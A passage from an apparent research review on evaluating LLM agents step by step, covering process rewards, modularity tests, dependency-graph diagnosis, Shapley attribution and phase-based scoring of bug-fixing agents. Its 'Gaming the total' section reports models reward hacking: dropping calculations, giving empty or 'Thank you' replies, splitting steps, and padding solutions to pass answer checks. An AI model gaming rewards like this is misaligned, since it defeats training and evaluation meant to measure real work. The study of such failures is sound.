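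The usual reply is to include history in the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limit applies to rewards defined on the same states that describe the environment. If the state also records which date format the agent wrote, the reading step can earn 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. An agent with ten possible actions at each step has 100 million possible action sequences after eight steps, before counting different observations. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. Recording only the date format would add far fewer states, but somebody has to know in advance that the format will matter.

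Process reward models for language models commonly take the whole prefix as input, so the theorem doesn't rule out what they do. But this means they don't score each step in isolation. In the date-format task, the reading step now receives all the credit or blame. A reward computed from the entire run at its last step can express any preference over runs, but it is an outcome score.

Evaluators could also keep several totals instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several dimensions can characterise any set of policies of the kind described above. Evaluators would still have to decide how to judge the totals together.

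### Tying scores to the result

*ARCO* keeps the step scores and ties their sum to the outcome. The sum is exact only in its initial training data. Later in training, the scoring model incurs a penalty of

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N − R)²,

where sₜ is the score for step t and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This pushes the sum towards the outcome but does not say how to divide it. In a successful run of four steps, the penalty is zero if every step gets 0.25, and also if the last step gets 1 and the others get 0.

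The resulting scores are much more informative about the last step than about earlier ones. ARCO's agents answer questions that need several searches. When researchers compared a random correct run with a random wrong one, the score for the final answer was higher in the correct run 82% to 87% of the time. For searches, the figure was 58% to 65%, compared with 50% by chance. The paper attributes this gap to the sum constraint. But part of it would probably remain even with perfect scores, because an agent can search well and still give the wrong answer.

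The scores were still useful for training. In all six combinations of model and dataset, agents trained with ARCO gave more exactly correct answers than those trained with competing methods, though the margins were often small. On one dataset, ARCO reached 42.8% against 41.0% for the best alternative, or nine more questions out of 500. Hiding the prefix from the scoring model lowered accuracy in every combination, but by no more than 1.8 percentage points. This small drop is only weak evidence that context matters little, because these agents could make at most three or six searches.

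Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, take the other route and score the completed run during training. For each software bug, a language model writes a rubric that covers such things as which functions the agent should find, what kind of edit it should make and whether it should avoid repeating useless tests. The score is

s(run) = w₁q₁(run) + w₂q₂(run) + … + w_Kq_K(run),

where q_k measures how well the run meets criterion k and w_k is that criterion's weight. Each criterion applies to the whole run, so it can cover a dependence between steps, such as whether the agent tested its code after the last edit.

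A rubric score is still a sum, but over criteria instead of steps. If a bug needs changes in two files, a rubric with one criterion per file would give half credit for changing only one, even though that change is useless alone. A single criterion that requires both changes would avoid this. The person or model writing the rubric therefore has to notice that the changes only work together, much as a reward designer has to know which history to record.

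Han and colleagues also ensure that a failed run never scores higher than a successful one. A failed run earns (1 − γ)s and a successful run earns γ + (1 − γ)s, where s is the rubric score from 0 to 1 and γ is a number between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, failed runs earn at most 0.3 and successful ones at least 0.7. The rubric therefore only affects how a run ranks among runs with the same outcome. Compared with training on test results alone, this method raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 36.2% to 38.9% for a small model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a larger one, while using about 10% fewer tokens. Each gain amounts to about a dozen of the 500 tasks.

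Step scores are used again when the trained agent works on a new bug. The agent proposes several next actions, and the evaluator scores the run so far with each one added. This raised the larger model's resolve rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts in parallel reached 69.9% and took 64 minutes per bug instead of 37. All the proposed actions share the same prefix, so the evaluator only has to compare them with each other, not add up scores from different points in the run.

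### Gaming the total

A poor combining rule misranks runs, and in training it also teaches the model to produce whatever the rule scores highly. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths problems and compared two combining rules, using the same process reward model to score each step of the solution. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates to the model, and by 80 updates average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%. When they used the minimum instead, training remained stable for over 200 updates and accuracy reached 49.3%.

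The reward model gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem, and negative scores to incorrect calculations. Summing these scores made the discussion more likely and the calculations less likely, until the trained model only discussed problems and stopped solving them. Using the minimum step score instead made every step of a wrong solution less likely, with the largest reduction at the first incorrect step.

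Cheng and colleagues identify summation as the main cause, and a later survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), repeats this claim. But whether summation causes the problem depends on what the scores measure. Useless steps can inflate a sum of correctness scores but not a sum of exact value increments. Agents may be especially prone to this inflation, since they can reopen files or rerun tests any number of times.

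The minimum has the opposite weakness. An extra step can lower it but never raise it, so a model can score well by doing almost nothing. When process scores were the only reward, models trained with the minimum began gaming it again after about 270 updates, giving irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or no reply at all. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more steps will follow. The combining rule can't correct the problem, because the minimum of one harmless step is that step's score.

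When a run's score is the average of its step scores, a model can raise it by splitting correct steps into smaller ones. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a reward for maths solutions that gives 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to the reward model's overall verdict. If three of four steps are correct, the share of correct steps contributes 0.30 to the reward. If the model splits each correct step into three, nine of ten steps are correct and the contribution rises to 0.36, although the mathematics is the same. For their main results, they used only the overall verdict, which the reward model gives after checking each step. Training with this reward produced an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training against the known answers.

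Checking some final answers helps limit gaming. When Cheng and colleagues added a reward for correct answers on about 800 of their 8,000 problems, training stayed stable and accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. But the check has to be reliable. In another experiment, they also rewarded correct answers but doubled the process rewards. The model started producing long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

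## Modular systems, where the boundaries between steps are built in

Engineers can limit how much steps depend on one another by assembling an agent from modules, which are separately built parts with declared inputs and outputs. One module might receive a bug report and return the name of a file, and the next might receive that file and return an edit. If the second module receives nothing else, an evaluator can test it by giving it files and inspecting its edits.

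A box on a diagram doesn't guarantee this, but an evaluator can check it by comparing how a part behaves on its declared inputs alone with how it behaves inside the full run. In symbols, Cohen and Cohen's condition for a modular step is

P(yᵢ, given fᵢ and xᵢ) = P(yᵢ, given fᵢ, xᵢ and everything before them in the run),

where fᵢ is the kind of step, xᵢ its declared inputs and yᵢ its output. The condition compares probabilities because a language model may give different outputs for the same input.

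The test's result depends on which inputs the designer declares. If an agent's declared input is the whole prefix, the two sides are the same by definition and every step passes, so the test is informative only when the declared inputs are much smaller than the prefix.

### Pipelines and free agents

In a fixed pipeline, ordinary software decides which stage comes next and what input it receives. *Pairing Matters* (2026) describes coding systems like this, where the model produces each stage's output and the surrounding program decides when to move on and when to stop. In SWE-agent and several other systems in the same comparison, the model chooses every action.

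An agent of the second kind usually keeps its whole history in the model's context. When it works on several independent subtasks in one session, every call to the model includes the history of all the earlier subtasks, as *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out. In the date-parsing run, the wrong file from step 2 would still be in the context when the model revised its edit at step 7.

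This history can affect how well the agent works. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran the same model on the same 169 coding tasks with room for only 20,480 tokens. With the full conversation in order, the agent completely solved 43 tasks. When the surrounding program shortened old tool results and intervened if the work stalled, it solved 72. Because the experiment made both changes together, the shorter history may not explain the whole improvement.

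*RobotUse* (2026) uses a main agent that hands each subgoal to a subagent with its own context and gets back a written report. This design succeeded in 45.0% of 120 episodes, compared with 40.8% for a single agent doing everything in one conversation. The difference is only five episodes, but the single agent also read 4.2 times as much text per call.

Boundaries can also reduce accuracy. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that accuracy fell by up to 40.5 percentage points when a pipeline's later stages could no longer see the original problem. On one set of maths problems, padding the prompt with filler text recovered none of the loss, so the later stage needed the problem itself. Suppose the first stage reads a word problem and passes on the numbers 3 and 12, but not the fact that 12 is the total. The second stage can add them correctly and still get the wrong answer. The paper recommends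 showing the problem again after a handover that loses information, which improves accuracy by making the boundary less strict.

A stage's accuracy when tested alone may not carry over to the pipeline, even when every stage is modular. *Atlas* (2026) multiplied the stand-alone accuracies of the stages to predict which versions of a pipeline would do best. For a pipeline that retrieves documents and answers questions from them, the rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.295, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a larger workflow, it was 0.068. In each of the three workflows tested, none of the five versions predicted to do best was among the actual five best.

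Multiplying the modules' separate test scores can give the wrong accuracy for the whole pipeline, partly because earlier stages change the inputs that later stages receive. Suppose one search module returns a single document, which is the right one 80% of the time, and another returns twenty documents, which include the right one 95% of the time. A reading module answers correctly 90% of the time when tested with the right document alone. Multiplying gives an accuracy of 72% for the pipeline with the first search module and about 86% with the second. But if the reading module is right only 60% of the time when the right document is mixed with nineteen others, the second pipeline's accuracy is 57%. The reading module is still modular, since its behaviour depends only on the documents it receives, but those documents are harder to work with than the ones used in testing.

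### Forcing a step to be modular

Cohen and Cohen also devised a way to test for modularity. Their prompts present each kind of reasoning step as a named, Python-style function, with example inputs and outputs but no code. The model answers a new question by writing out a series of function calls and their results. Because each step has a name and inputs, researchers can have the model perform a single call in isolation. To force a step to be modular, they replace its original output with the output from the isolated call, then have the model write the rest again.

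Cohen and Cohen tried this on a task that asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is implausible because Cazorla plays soccer. One step names the player's sport, another names the action's sport, and a later step compares the two. Cohen and Cohen deliberately removed the player's sport from the comparison step's declared inputs, so the step could not make the comparison from those inputs alone.

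| Version of the comparison step | Final accuracy | Same output as in the full text | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | | |
| Altered, with the earlier text visible | 98.4% | | 4.30 |
| Altered, performed in isolation | 97.4% | 56.8% | 4.65 |

The altered step did no harm while the earlier text was visible, because the model could read the missing sport a few lines up. In isolation, the step gave the same output only 56.8% of the time, which is poor for a question with two possible answers. Yet final accuracy barely changed. When the model continued from the bad output, it often added a second comparison with the earlier text in view and got it right.

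Final accuracy is therefore a weak test of modularity. One step depended heavily on undeclared information, but a later step repaired the fault, so it had almost no effect on the result. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have missed this serious fault, which scoring the step in isolation would have revealed. For this reason, Cohen and Cohen also compared the number and order of the steps the model used. Accuracy was the least sensitive of the three measures across their tests.

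Most of the steps they had not altered looked more modular. In 12 language tasks, they forced 25 steps to be modular and found a significant change for only three, one of which may have had another cause. Among seven steps from more algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating a logical expression, one was clearly non-modular, another probably was, and three were unclear. But failing to detect a change is weak evidence that none exists, especially with about 30 examples per task. Context also often helped the model. On 16 steps whose outputs a program could check, it was right 91.0% of the time in isolation and 97.5% within the full text.

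### Modules that leak and modules that do nothing

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, applied a similar idea to a working agent that rates job descriptions against a candidate's CV. Its modules are text files that the software joins into one prompt, so the model can read all of them while applying any one. When the researchers added an irrelevant entry to a shared rules file, the CV score, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose by an average of 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31). Neither adding a 200-line module about evaluating recipes nor changing the formatting had a clear effect.

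None of the agent's recommendations changed, so a test of its decisions would have missed the shift, much as final accuracy did in the sports task. But the evidence is thin because it comes from only 12 job descriptions. Lin and Liu also chose the CV score because it depended most directly on the table they had edited, so the two parts were less separate than the recipe module was.

A module can also pass an isolation test yet contribute nothing to the run. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) audited an agent system with 25 modules named after parts of a cognitive architecture. Eighteen computed values that never reached the system's output, and none of the other seven influenced what the system did next. Such modules might still score well on their own tasks and behave the same inside and outside the run.

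Isolated testing is best justified when the module is ordinary code. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) tests each layer of the software around an agent without calling the language model. These layers always return the same output for the same input, so each can be tested against an exact expected result. The tests can't show whether the model uses the layers' output well.

### Scoring steps with a dependency graph

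AgentEval, the step-level system from Guo and colleagues, falls between scoring each step in isolation and judging the whole run at once. It represents which steps fed into which as a directed acyclic graph, meaning the arrows between steps never form a loop. An LLM judge rates each step from 1 to 5 on measures suited to the step's type.

| Type of step | What the judge rates |
|---|---|
| Planning | Completeness and feasibility |
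| Choosing a tool | Accuracy and relevance of the choice |
| Filling in the tool's parameters | Correctness and completeness |
| Executing the call | Success and validity of the result |
| Writing the answer | Faithfulness to the results, completeness and coherence |

The judge compares the plan with the user's request, but compares each later step with the input that step received. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, the agent wrongly selects the exchange tool, and the next step fills in the exchange form correctly. Both steps would fail if the judge compared them with the request, but the second step is correct given its input, so the developer sees one fault to fix. A later step still gets a low score if it makes the problem worse.

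When a step scores below its threshold, AgentEval checks the steps that fed into it. If any of those also scored below their thresholds, it marks the failure as propagated from the one with the lowest score. Otherwise, it marks the step as a root cause. This rule can go wrong when two faults are unrelated. If the agent chose the wrong tool and then mistyped the order number, AgentEval would trace the typing error back to the choice of tool. Experts annotated only 150 of the 450 test cases, so the finding that 63% of failures had propagated probably relies on this rule and may count some unrelated faults as propagated.

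The graph still helped the judge catch more of the failures, as described earlier, and it reduced the false positive rate from 15% to 7%. AgentEval identified the root cause in 72% of cases, against 38% for the same judge without the graph. Pairs of human experts agreed on the root cause 81% of the time. The researchers also checked 30 failed runs by replacing the supposed root cause with a correct output and re-evaluating the later steps. This confirmed the diagnosis in 26 runs, although the judge may have scored the later steps higher partly because the context looked better.

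AgentEval also combines its step scores into a score for the workflow:

Q = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / (w₁/q₁ + w₂/q₂ + … + w_N/q_N),

where qᵢ is a step's score and its weight wᵢ is one more than the number of steps that depend on it, directly or indirectly. This is a weighted harmonic mean, which low scores pull down more than they would an ordinary mean. In a chain of four steps, a score of 1 at the second step and 5 everywhere else gives 2.3. If the last step gets the 1 instead, the result is 3.6. The weights suit a search for faults that spread, but they are odd as a measure of quality, because a useless final answer fails the customer either way.

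Even in these short, mostly fixed workflows, about 12% of runs did not fit a graph without loops, usually because the agent retried something. AgentEval can unroll short loops into a sequence, but Guo and colleagues estimate that 25% to 35% of coding agents' runs do not fit such a graph, because those agents repeatedly edit and test. On SWE-bench coding runs, AgentEval caught 78% of failures but identified the root cause in only 52% of cases. In simulations, the graph's advantage in catching failures fell below five percentage points once about 60% of runs did not fit.

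When an agent carries its whole history, any step may depend on any earlier one. The eight-step date-parsing run therefore has 28 possible arrows between steps. A graph that included all of them would be accurate, but it would do little to narrow down the cause of a failure.

### Measuring what each module contributes

Modules have a clear advantage over the steps of a free agent because researchers can swap them. To divide the resulting change in performance among several modules, researchers often use the Shapley value, which *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) traces to a 1953 work on dividing the gains from cooperation fairly. The method adds the modules in every possible order, records how much each one improves the result when added, and averages those improvements for each module.

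Suppose an agent has a planning module and an action module, and researchers can replace either with a stronger version. The table gives success rates for two imaginary systems.

| Stronger modules | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Planning only | 30% | 40% |
| Action only | 50% | 60% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

In system 1, the stronger planner raises the score by 10 points if it is added first (from 20 to 30) and by 30 points if it is added second (from 50 to 80). Its Shapley value is the average, 20 points. The action module raises the score by 30 points if added first and 50 if added second, so its value is 40. The two values add up to the whole gain of 60 points.

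System 2 has the same Shapley values as system 1, although its planner adds 20 points in either order. The separability test from the previous section gives 20 points for system 1 and zero for system 2, so only system 1 has an interaction. The Shapley values don't show this difference because they split the interaction equally between the modules.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used this method on agents with modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a weak model, Llama 3 8B, running all four modules. For each of nine other models, they tested all 16 ways of dividing the modules between Llama and the other model, on shopping, travel, maths and other tasks. A module's contribution depended heavily on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's action module contributed 44 points in maths but 7 in operating a computer through typed commands. Its reasoning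 module contributed 46 points in the typed-command tasks.

The study also offers some support for scoring steps separately. The researchers split successful runs on 238 algebra questions into 2,180 single steps. Each model responded to each step, and another language model rated the responses. Across models, the ratings correlated with the measured Shapley values at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action, so a model that did well on isolated planning steps tended to improve the agent more when it took over the planning module.

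These correlations compare models, so they don't show that a highly rated step contributed more to its own run. A generally stronger model would probably get better ratings and also contribute more, whether or not the ratings captured anything specific to planning. The steps also came only from successful runs, which leaves out the situations an agent gets into after a mistake. If the comparison covered all nine models, a correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

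Yang and colleagues then built agents from the modules with the highest Shapley values, even when these came from different models. This is a good practical test of whether the values add up. The mixed agent beat the best single model in four of the seven task groups and equalled it in two. In maths it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% achieved with Qwen 2.5 in all four modules. The values were therefore a useful but imperfect guide to choosing modules.

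### A factorial experiment on agent components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of instructions in the prompt. A factorial experiment like this can measure how each component's effect changes depending on which others are present. The main test had Llama 3.1 8B answer 100 questions that required information from several articles. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how much the words of the agent's answer overlapped with those of the correct answer.

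Liu first fitted a model with no interactions:

score = c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅,

where sᵢ is 1 if the agent has component i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that component's fixed effect. This explained 91.6% of the variance, the differences in score among the 32 combinations. Adding a term for every pair of components raised the figure to 93.7%, but made the model worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit (74.8% instead of 87.2%). Liu concludes that developers can assess the components independently.

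However, based on the full list of scores, tool use alone accounts for about 86 percentage points of the 91.6%. The 16 agents with tool use averaged 0.204, and the 16 without it averaged 0.043. Liu acknowledges that part of this difference arose because the tool instructions included the command for submitting an answer. Among the 16 agents with tools, fixed effects for the other four components explain only about 37% of the variance, and the rest is some mixture of interactions and chance.

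The same experiment appeared to show strong interactions between components. Liu searched for cases where a component helped more when added to a larger set of components than to a smaller one. In 18 of the 20 largest cases, the component lowered the score when added to the smaller set and raised it when added to the larger one. For example, adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254.

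Chance may explain much of these changes. The 20 changes are the most extreme of 325 comparisons, and none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They also come from a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in a model's output. When Liu repeated some of the combinations with ten seeds, the agent that had scored 0.254 averaged 0.170.

| Components | One seed | Average of ten seeds |
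|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use and reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tool use and structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tool use, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Interaction | 0.126 | 0.045 |

With one seed, reflection lowers the agent's score by 0.072 without structured reasoning and raises it by 0.054 with structured reasoning. With ten seeds, the drop is 0.040 and the gain is 0.005. The interaction remains but is about a third of the size, and reflection is now roughly neutral, rather than helpful, when combined with structured reasoning.

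So neither result shows whether components interact. A high share of explained variance can hide interactions when one component dominates, and 32 noisy scores are too few to estimate ten pairwise effects well. The fixed effects are enough for a developer to conclude safely that this agent needs tools, but not to decide whether to add reflection.

The answer also changes with the model. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding reflection to tool use raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441. For Claude Haiku 4.5, every combination tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Interactions might therefore matter less for stronger models, at least on questions like these, where each agent could take only four steps.

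Components also interact in longer coding tasks. *Beyond the Model* (2026) added six components to a simple coding agent that had to write whole programs. With the model Qwen3.7-Max, specialised subagents alone raised the score by 5.9 points and a set of tools by 4.6, while compressing the history lowered it by 4.9. All six together raised it by 7.4, which the paper reports is not the sum of their separate effects. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 set-ups and found that managing the history helped most when the model had little room for it. A planning component made weaker models more successful, but mainly made stronger ones cheaper to run.

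We could learn little about scoring steps even from a perfect additive fit, because a component is present throughout a run and researchers measure its average effect over many tasks. Effects can be additive on average even when they aren't additive in any single task. In the previous section, one task required both of two parts and another required only one of them, so neither was additive. But if half the tasks are of each kind, the average success rate is 0 with neither part, 0.5 with either one and 1 with both, so each part appears to add 0.5. Liu's data contain a hint of this. On 19 questions, the agent succeeded with tool use alone but failed with all five components, and the component that caused the failure differed from question to question.

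## Locating, understanding and fixing a bug

Scoring by phase works better for bug fixing than for most agent work, because each phase produces something an evaluator can check without judging every action that led to it.

| Phase | Product | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | Files and lines | Compare them with the lines that the accepted fix changed |
| Understanding | A diagnosis, or a test that reproduces the bug | See whether the test fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one |
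| Fixing | A patch, which is a set of changes to the code | Run the benchmark's hidden tests |
| Checking the fix | Test results | Run the same tests again |

The check on locating treats the accepted fix as the only good one. An agent could also fix the date crash by correcting the code that passes badly formatted dates to the parser. Its patch might pass every hidden test even though the check would mark the file it changed as wrong.

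SWE-Explore, a benchmark described in The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, scores only the search phase. For each of its 848 problems, the researchers collected at least two successful runs by strong models and extracted the files and lines those runs had examined. This allows for more than one route, but an agent that recognised the bug from a file none of those runs opened could still lose credit.

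Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, isolated the editing instead. An oracle (a source of correct answers) told the agent where to work, and only the way of presenting the code varied. The study scored the agent on whether it resolved the issue, so an unusual edit that worked still counted as a success.

### Fixed stages and free agents

Some coding systems build the phases into their design. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Agentless, from 2024. It locates the code to change, edits it, and writes a test to reproduce the bug. It then checks the edits with that test and with regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Because each stage passes a definite output to the next, an evaluator can replace a wrong location with the right one and see whether the later stages then succeed. A stage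 could still fail the modularity test described earlier.

SWE-agent and OpenHands, another widely used coding agent, let the model choose each action. They still tend to follow a similar order, partly because their developers tell them to. SWE-agent's instructions recommend finding the relevant code, reproducing the error, editing the source and testing the fix. This shared order is therefore weak evidence that bug fixing naturally divides into these phases.

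A free agent can also return to an earlier phase. The date-parsing agent edits at step 5, tests at step 6 and edits again at step 7. Its log doesn't mark where each phase begins or ends, so the evaluator has to assign the phase labels afterwards.

### One command in two phases

In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated this labelling with a method called Graphectory. It turns a log into a graph in which each distinct action is a node and arrows show their order. Two of the researchers and a language model first labelled the agents' tools independently. All three sets of labels showed that some tools serve more than one phase, so the final rules also depend on whether the action involves a test file and whether the agent has already changed the program.

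- Editing the program counts as patching. Editing a test file counts as localisation before the first patch and as validation after it.
- Running a test counts as localisation before the first patch and as validation after it.
- Searching or reading files counts as localisation, except that reading a test file after a patch counts as validation.

These rules label the date-parsing run as four steps of localisation, then patching, validation, patching and validation. If the agent had run the test from step 6 before its first edit, the same command would have counted as localisation. This is reasonable because a test helps to find the bug before an edit and shows whether the edit worked afterwards. But it means that an evaluator can't identify a step's phase, let alone score the step, without knowing what came earlier.

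The rules can also mislabel ordinary debugging. Suppose the agent adds a line that prints each date before the parser reads it. Graphectory would label this edit as patching and count every later test as validation, so a careful diagnosis would look like a hasty patch even though the agent had not yet tried to fix anything.

Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. In AgentLens, Sahoo and colleagues count running tests with pytest, a standard testing tool, as verification. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, distinguish tests the agent wrote from tests already in the repository. The three schemes differ in how they classify running the repository's existing tests.

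| When the agent runs the existing tests | Graphectory | AgentLens | *From Plan to Action* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before its first edit | Localisation | Verification | Outside the standard plan |
| After its first edit | Validation | Verification | Outside the standard plan |

Both later schemes had very high agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Seven annotators reached 0.93 on AgentLens's labels, and two annotators and the automatic labels reached 0.99 in *From Plan to Action*. People can therefore apply each set of definitions consistently, but these figures don't measure which definitions are better.

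Liu, Chen and colleagues used Graphectory to study 4,000 runs by SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four language models. Resolved runs often moved coherently from locating the bug to patching it and validating the patch. Unresolved runs were more repetitive, backtracked more and produced larger graphs. This partly supports judging the process, but problem difficulty could explain part of the difference, because the agents also searched more widely and changed strategy more often on harder problems. Stronger models and more detailed instructions also produced more complex graphs, because the agents gathered more context and tested more thoroughly, so a large graph is not always a bad sign.

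Successful runs were often inefficient too. Two models using SWE-agent fixed the same bug in Django, a web framework, with almost identical patches. One took 15 steps, repeated a failed edit, and then ran a test it had written earlier. The other took nine steps, edited the file once and submitted the patch without running any test. The second run would score higher than the first if the scorer rewarded tidy editing, but lower if it rewarded validation.

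The researchers also applied Graphectory while agents were working. When it detected a problem, the software sent the agent a diagnostic message and sometimes returned the run to an earlier point. They tried this on 86 cases in which the agent had repeatedly run into trouble. The trouble disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and the resolution rate improved by an average of 11.9%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of resolved and unresolved runs, because the researchers changed the process and the outcome changed. But the message also gave the agent advice, so the improvement doesn't show that each flagged pattern had been causing failure.

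### Supplying the answer to one phase

To find out how much each phase matters, Li and colleagues gave SWE-agent correct information that it would normally have to find for itself. They took five kinds of this information, which they call signals, from the benchmarks' accepted fixes and tests.

| Signal | What the agent received |
|---|---|
| Reproduction test | The tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, and the command to run them |
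| Regression test | The command for the existing tests, and a list of those that must still pass |
| Edit location | The files, functions and lines that the accepted fix changed |
| Execution context | The chain of function calls leading to the fault, with the code around each call |
| API usage | The function calls that the accepted fix added or changed, with their arguments and any definitions from outside the language's built-in library |

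The agent was told to trust the information completely and had to discover everything else as usual, within 120 steps. The researchers ran each single-signal condition three times on four sets of tasks: 459 from SWE-bench Verified, 353 from SWE-bench-Live, and 220 Python and 211 Go tasks from SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Pro are newer and harder than SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 attempted all four sets, GPT-4o attempted only SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the other three.

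Every signal raised the success rate. Reproduction tests helped most, followed by execution context and API usage at about the same level, then edit location, then regression tests. The order was the same on every set except SWE-bench Verified, where edit location came second. Li and colleagues suggest that API usage helped less there because the tasks mostly involve built-in functions and popular libraries, which language models already handle well.

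Execution context helped much more when the program had crashed inside its own code and left an error trace, which happened in only about a quarter of the tasks. In the others, the program typically returned a wrong result without crashing. For those tasks, the researchers recorded the chain of calls at the place the accepted fix changed, which helped about as much as giving the agent the location.

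With all five signals, the agent succeeded at least 97% of the time in each of the four pairings of model and benchmark that the researchers tested, none of which used the Go tasks. They take this as evidence that the signals contain nearly everything an agent needs. However, the benchmark counts a fix as successful if it passes both kinds of test. An agent that can run these tests before submitting can keep revising until its fix passes, so the very high success rate is partly a result of the experiment's design.

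The same problem affects the first-place ranking of reproduction tests. Li and colleagues examined 50 patches and found none that deliberately worked around the tests. But the tests also help an agent that doesn't work around them, because they show exactly which behaviour the benchmark will check.

A second experiment largely avoids this advantage. A stronger model had 50 steps to work out one of the signals itself, and a weaker model then had 70 steps to solve the task using the result. The table shows how many percentage points each signal added to the weaker model's success rate on 100 tasks from each set.

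| Signal found by an agent | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live | Pro, Python | Pro, Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction test | 26 | 24 | 28 | 19 |
| Execution context | 14 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| API usage | 8 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Edit location | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Regression test | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Reproduction tests still ranked first on every set, by at least seven points. The stronger model may have passed on some of its general understanding through the tests, since writing a good test for the date bug requires working out what the parser should return. But the weaker model with these tests also beat the stronger model working alone. On each set, the combination solved more than four tasks that neither model had solved alone, although a few of those might have been solved because of the extra attempt.

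Inaccurate reproduction of a bug can significantly reduce success, according to Li and colleagues, who cite *LLM-based Agents for Automated Bug Fixing* (2024), a comparison of six systems. If the agent's test expects the wrong date, for example, the agent may edit correct code until the test passes. The score for this phase should therefore depend on whether the test is right, because giving credit for writing any test could reward a step that leads to failure.

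Finding the bug can still be important even though edit location ranks low. If an agent would have found the right lines anyway, telling it where they are saves some steps but rarely changes the outcome. Like a value increment, the gain from a signal measures how much better this agent does with the help than it would normally do alone.

### What a correct location is worth

Li and colleagues also supplied the signals in pairs, and the combined gains did not equal the sum of the separate gains. These are GPT-5's results on the Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

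| Signals supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Execution context | 31.7% |
| Execution context and edit location | 34.1% |
| Reproduction test and regression test | 56.8% |
| Reproduction test and edit location | 80.0% |

The first two rows show that edit location added 2.4 points for an agent that already had the execution context. If regression tests never lower the success rate, a reproduction test alone would give at most 56.8%, so adding edit location to it gained at least 80.0 − 56.8 = 23.2 points. In a set of 220 tasks, that is about 51 more successes, compared with five in the first case.

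The separability test from earlier needs the success rate with neither signal, but a comparison of two pairs does not. Write L for edit location, R for the reproduction test, C for execution context and f for the success rate. The interaction between L and R is

I(L, R) = f(L and R) − f(L) − f(R) + f(neither),

and I(L, C) has the same form. Subtracting one from the other cancels both f(L) and f(neither):

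I(L, R) − I(L, C) = [f(L and R) − f(R)] − [f(L and C) − f(C)] ≥ 23.2 − 2.4 = 20.8 points.

If the signals were additive, both interactions would be zero and so would the difference. At least one interaction must therefore be large. Taking logarithms doesn't remove the problem, because edit location multiplied the success rate by 1.08 in one case and by at least 1.41 in the other.

The two pairs probably differ in how much their signals overlap. Execution context often reveals the edit location already, especially where the researchers recorded the calls made there, so adding the location helps little. Similarly, either the stack trace or the error log was enough in the earlier task. A reproduction test shows what the program must do but not necessarily where to change it, so it overlaps less with the location and the two are more useful together.

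An evaluator can usefully check whether the agent found the right function, but giving a fixed number of points for it is harder to justify. A rubric that always awards 0.3 for the right location gives the same credit to an agent that has no idea what the fix must do and to one that already has a test showing exactly that. The location is likely to be much more useful to the second agent.

The interaction also matters when developers decide what to improve. Suppose a team tries a better search tool on an agent that already receives stack traces but never writes tests. The agent's score might rise by only two or three points, and the team might abandon the tool, even though it could be one of the best additions to an agent that reproduces bugs first. Li and colleagues similarly recommend improving several signals together.

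Averaging over tasks can hide interactions, as the previous section showed, but this one is visible even in the averages.

ORACLE-SWE scores only the outcome, so it doesn't penalise an unusual sequence of actions. But telling an agent to trust one location may discourage it from making a sound fix elsewhere.

### Whether agents follow the phases

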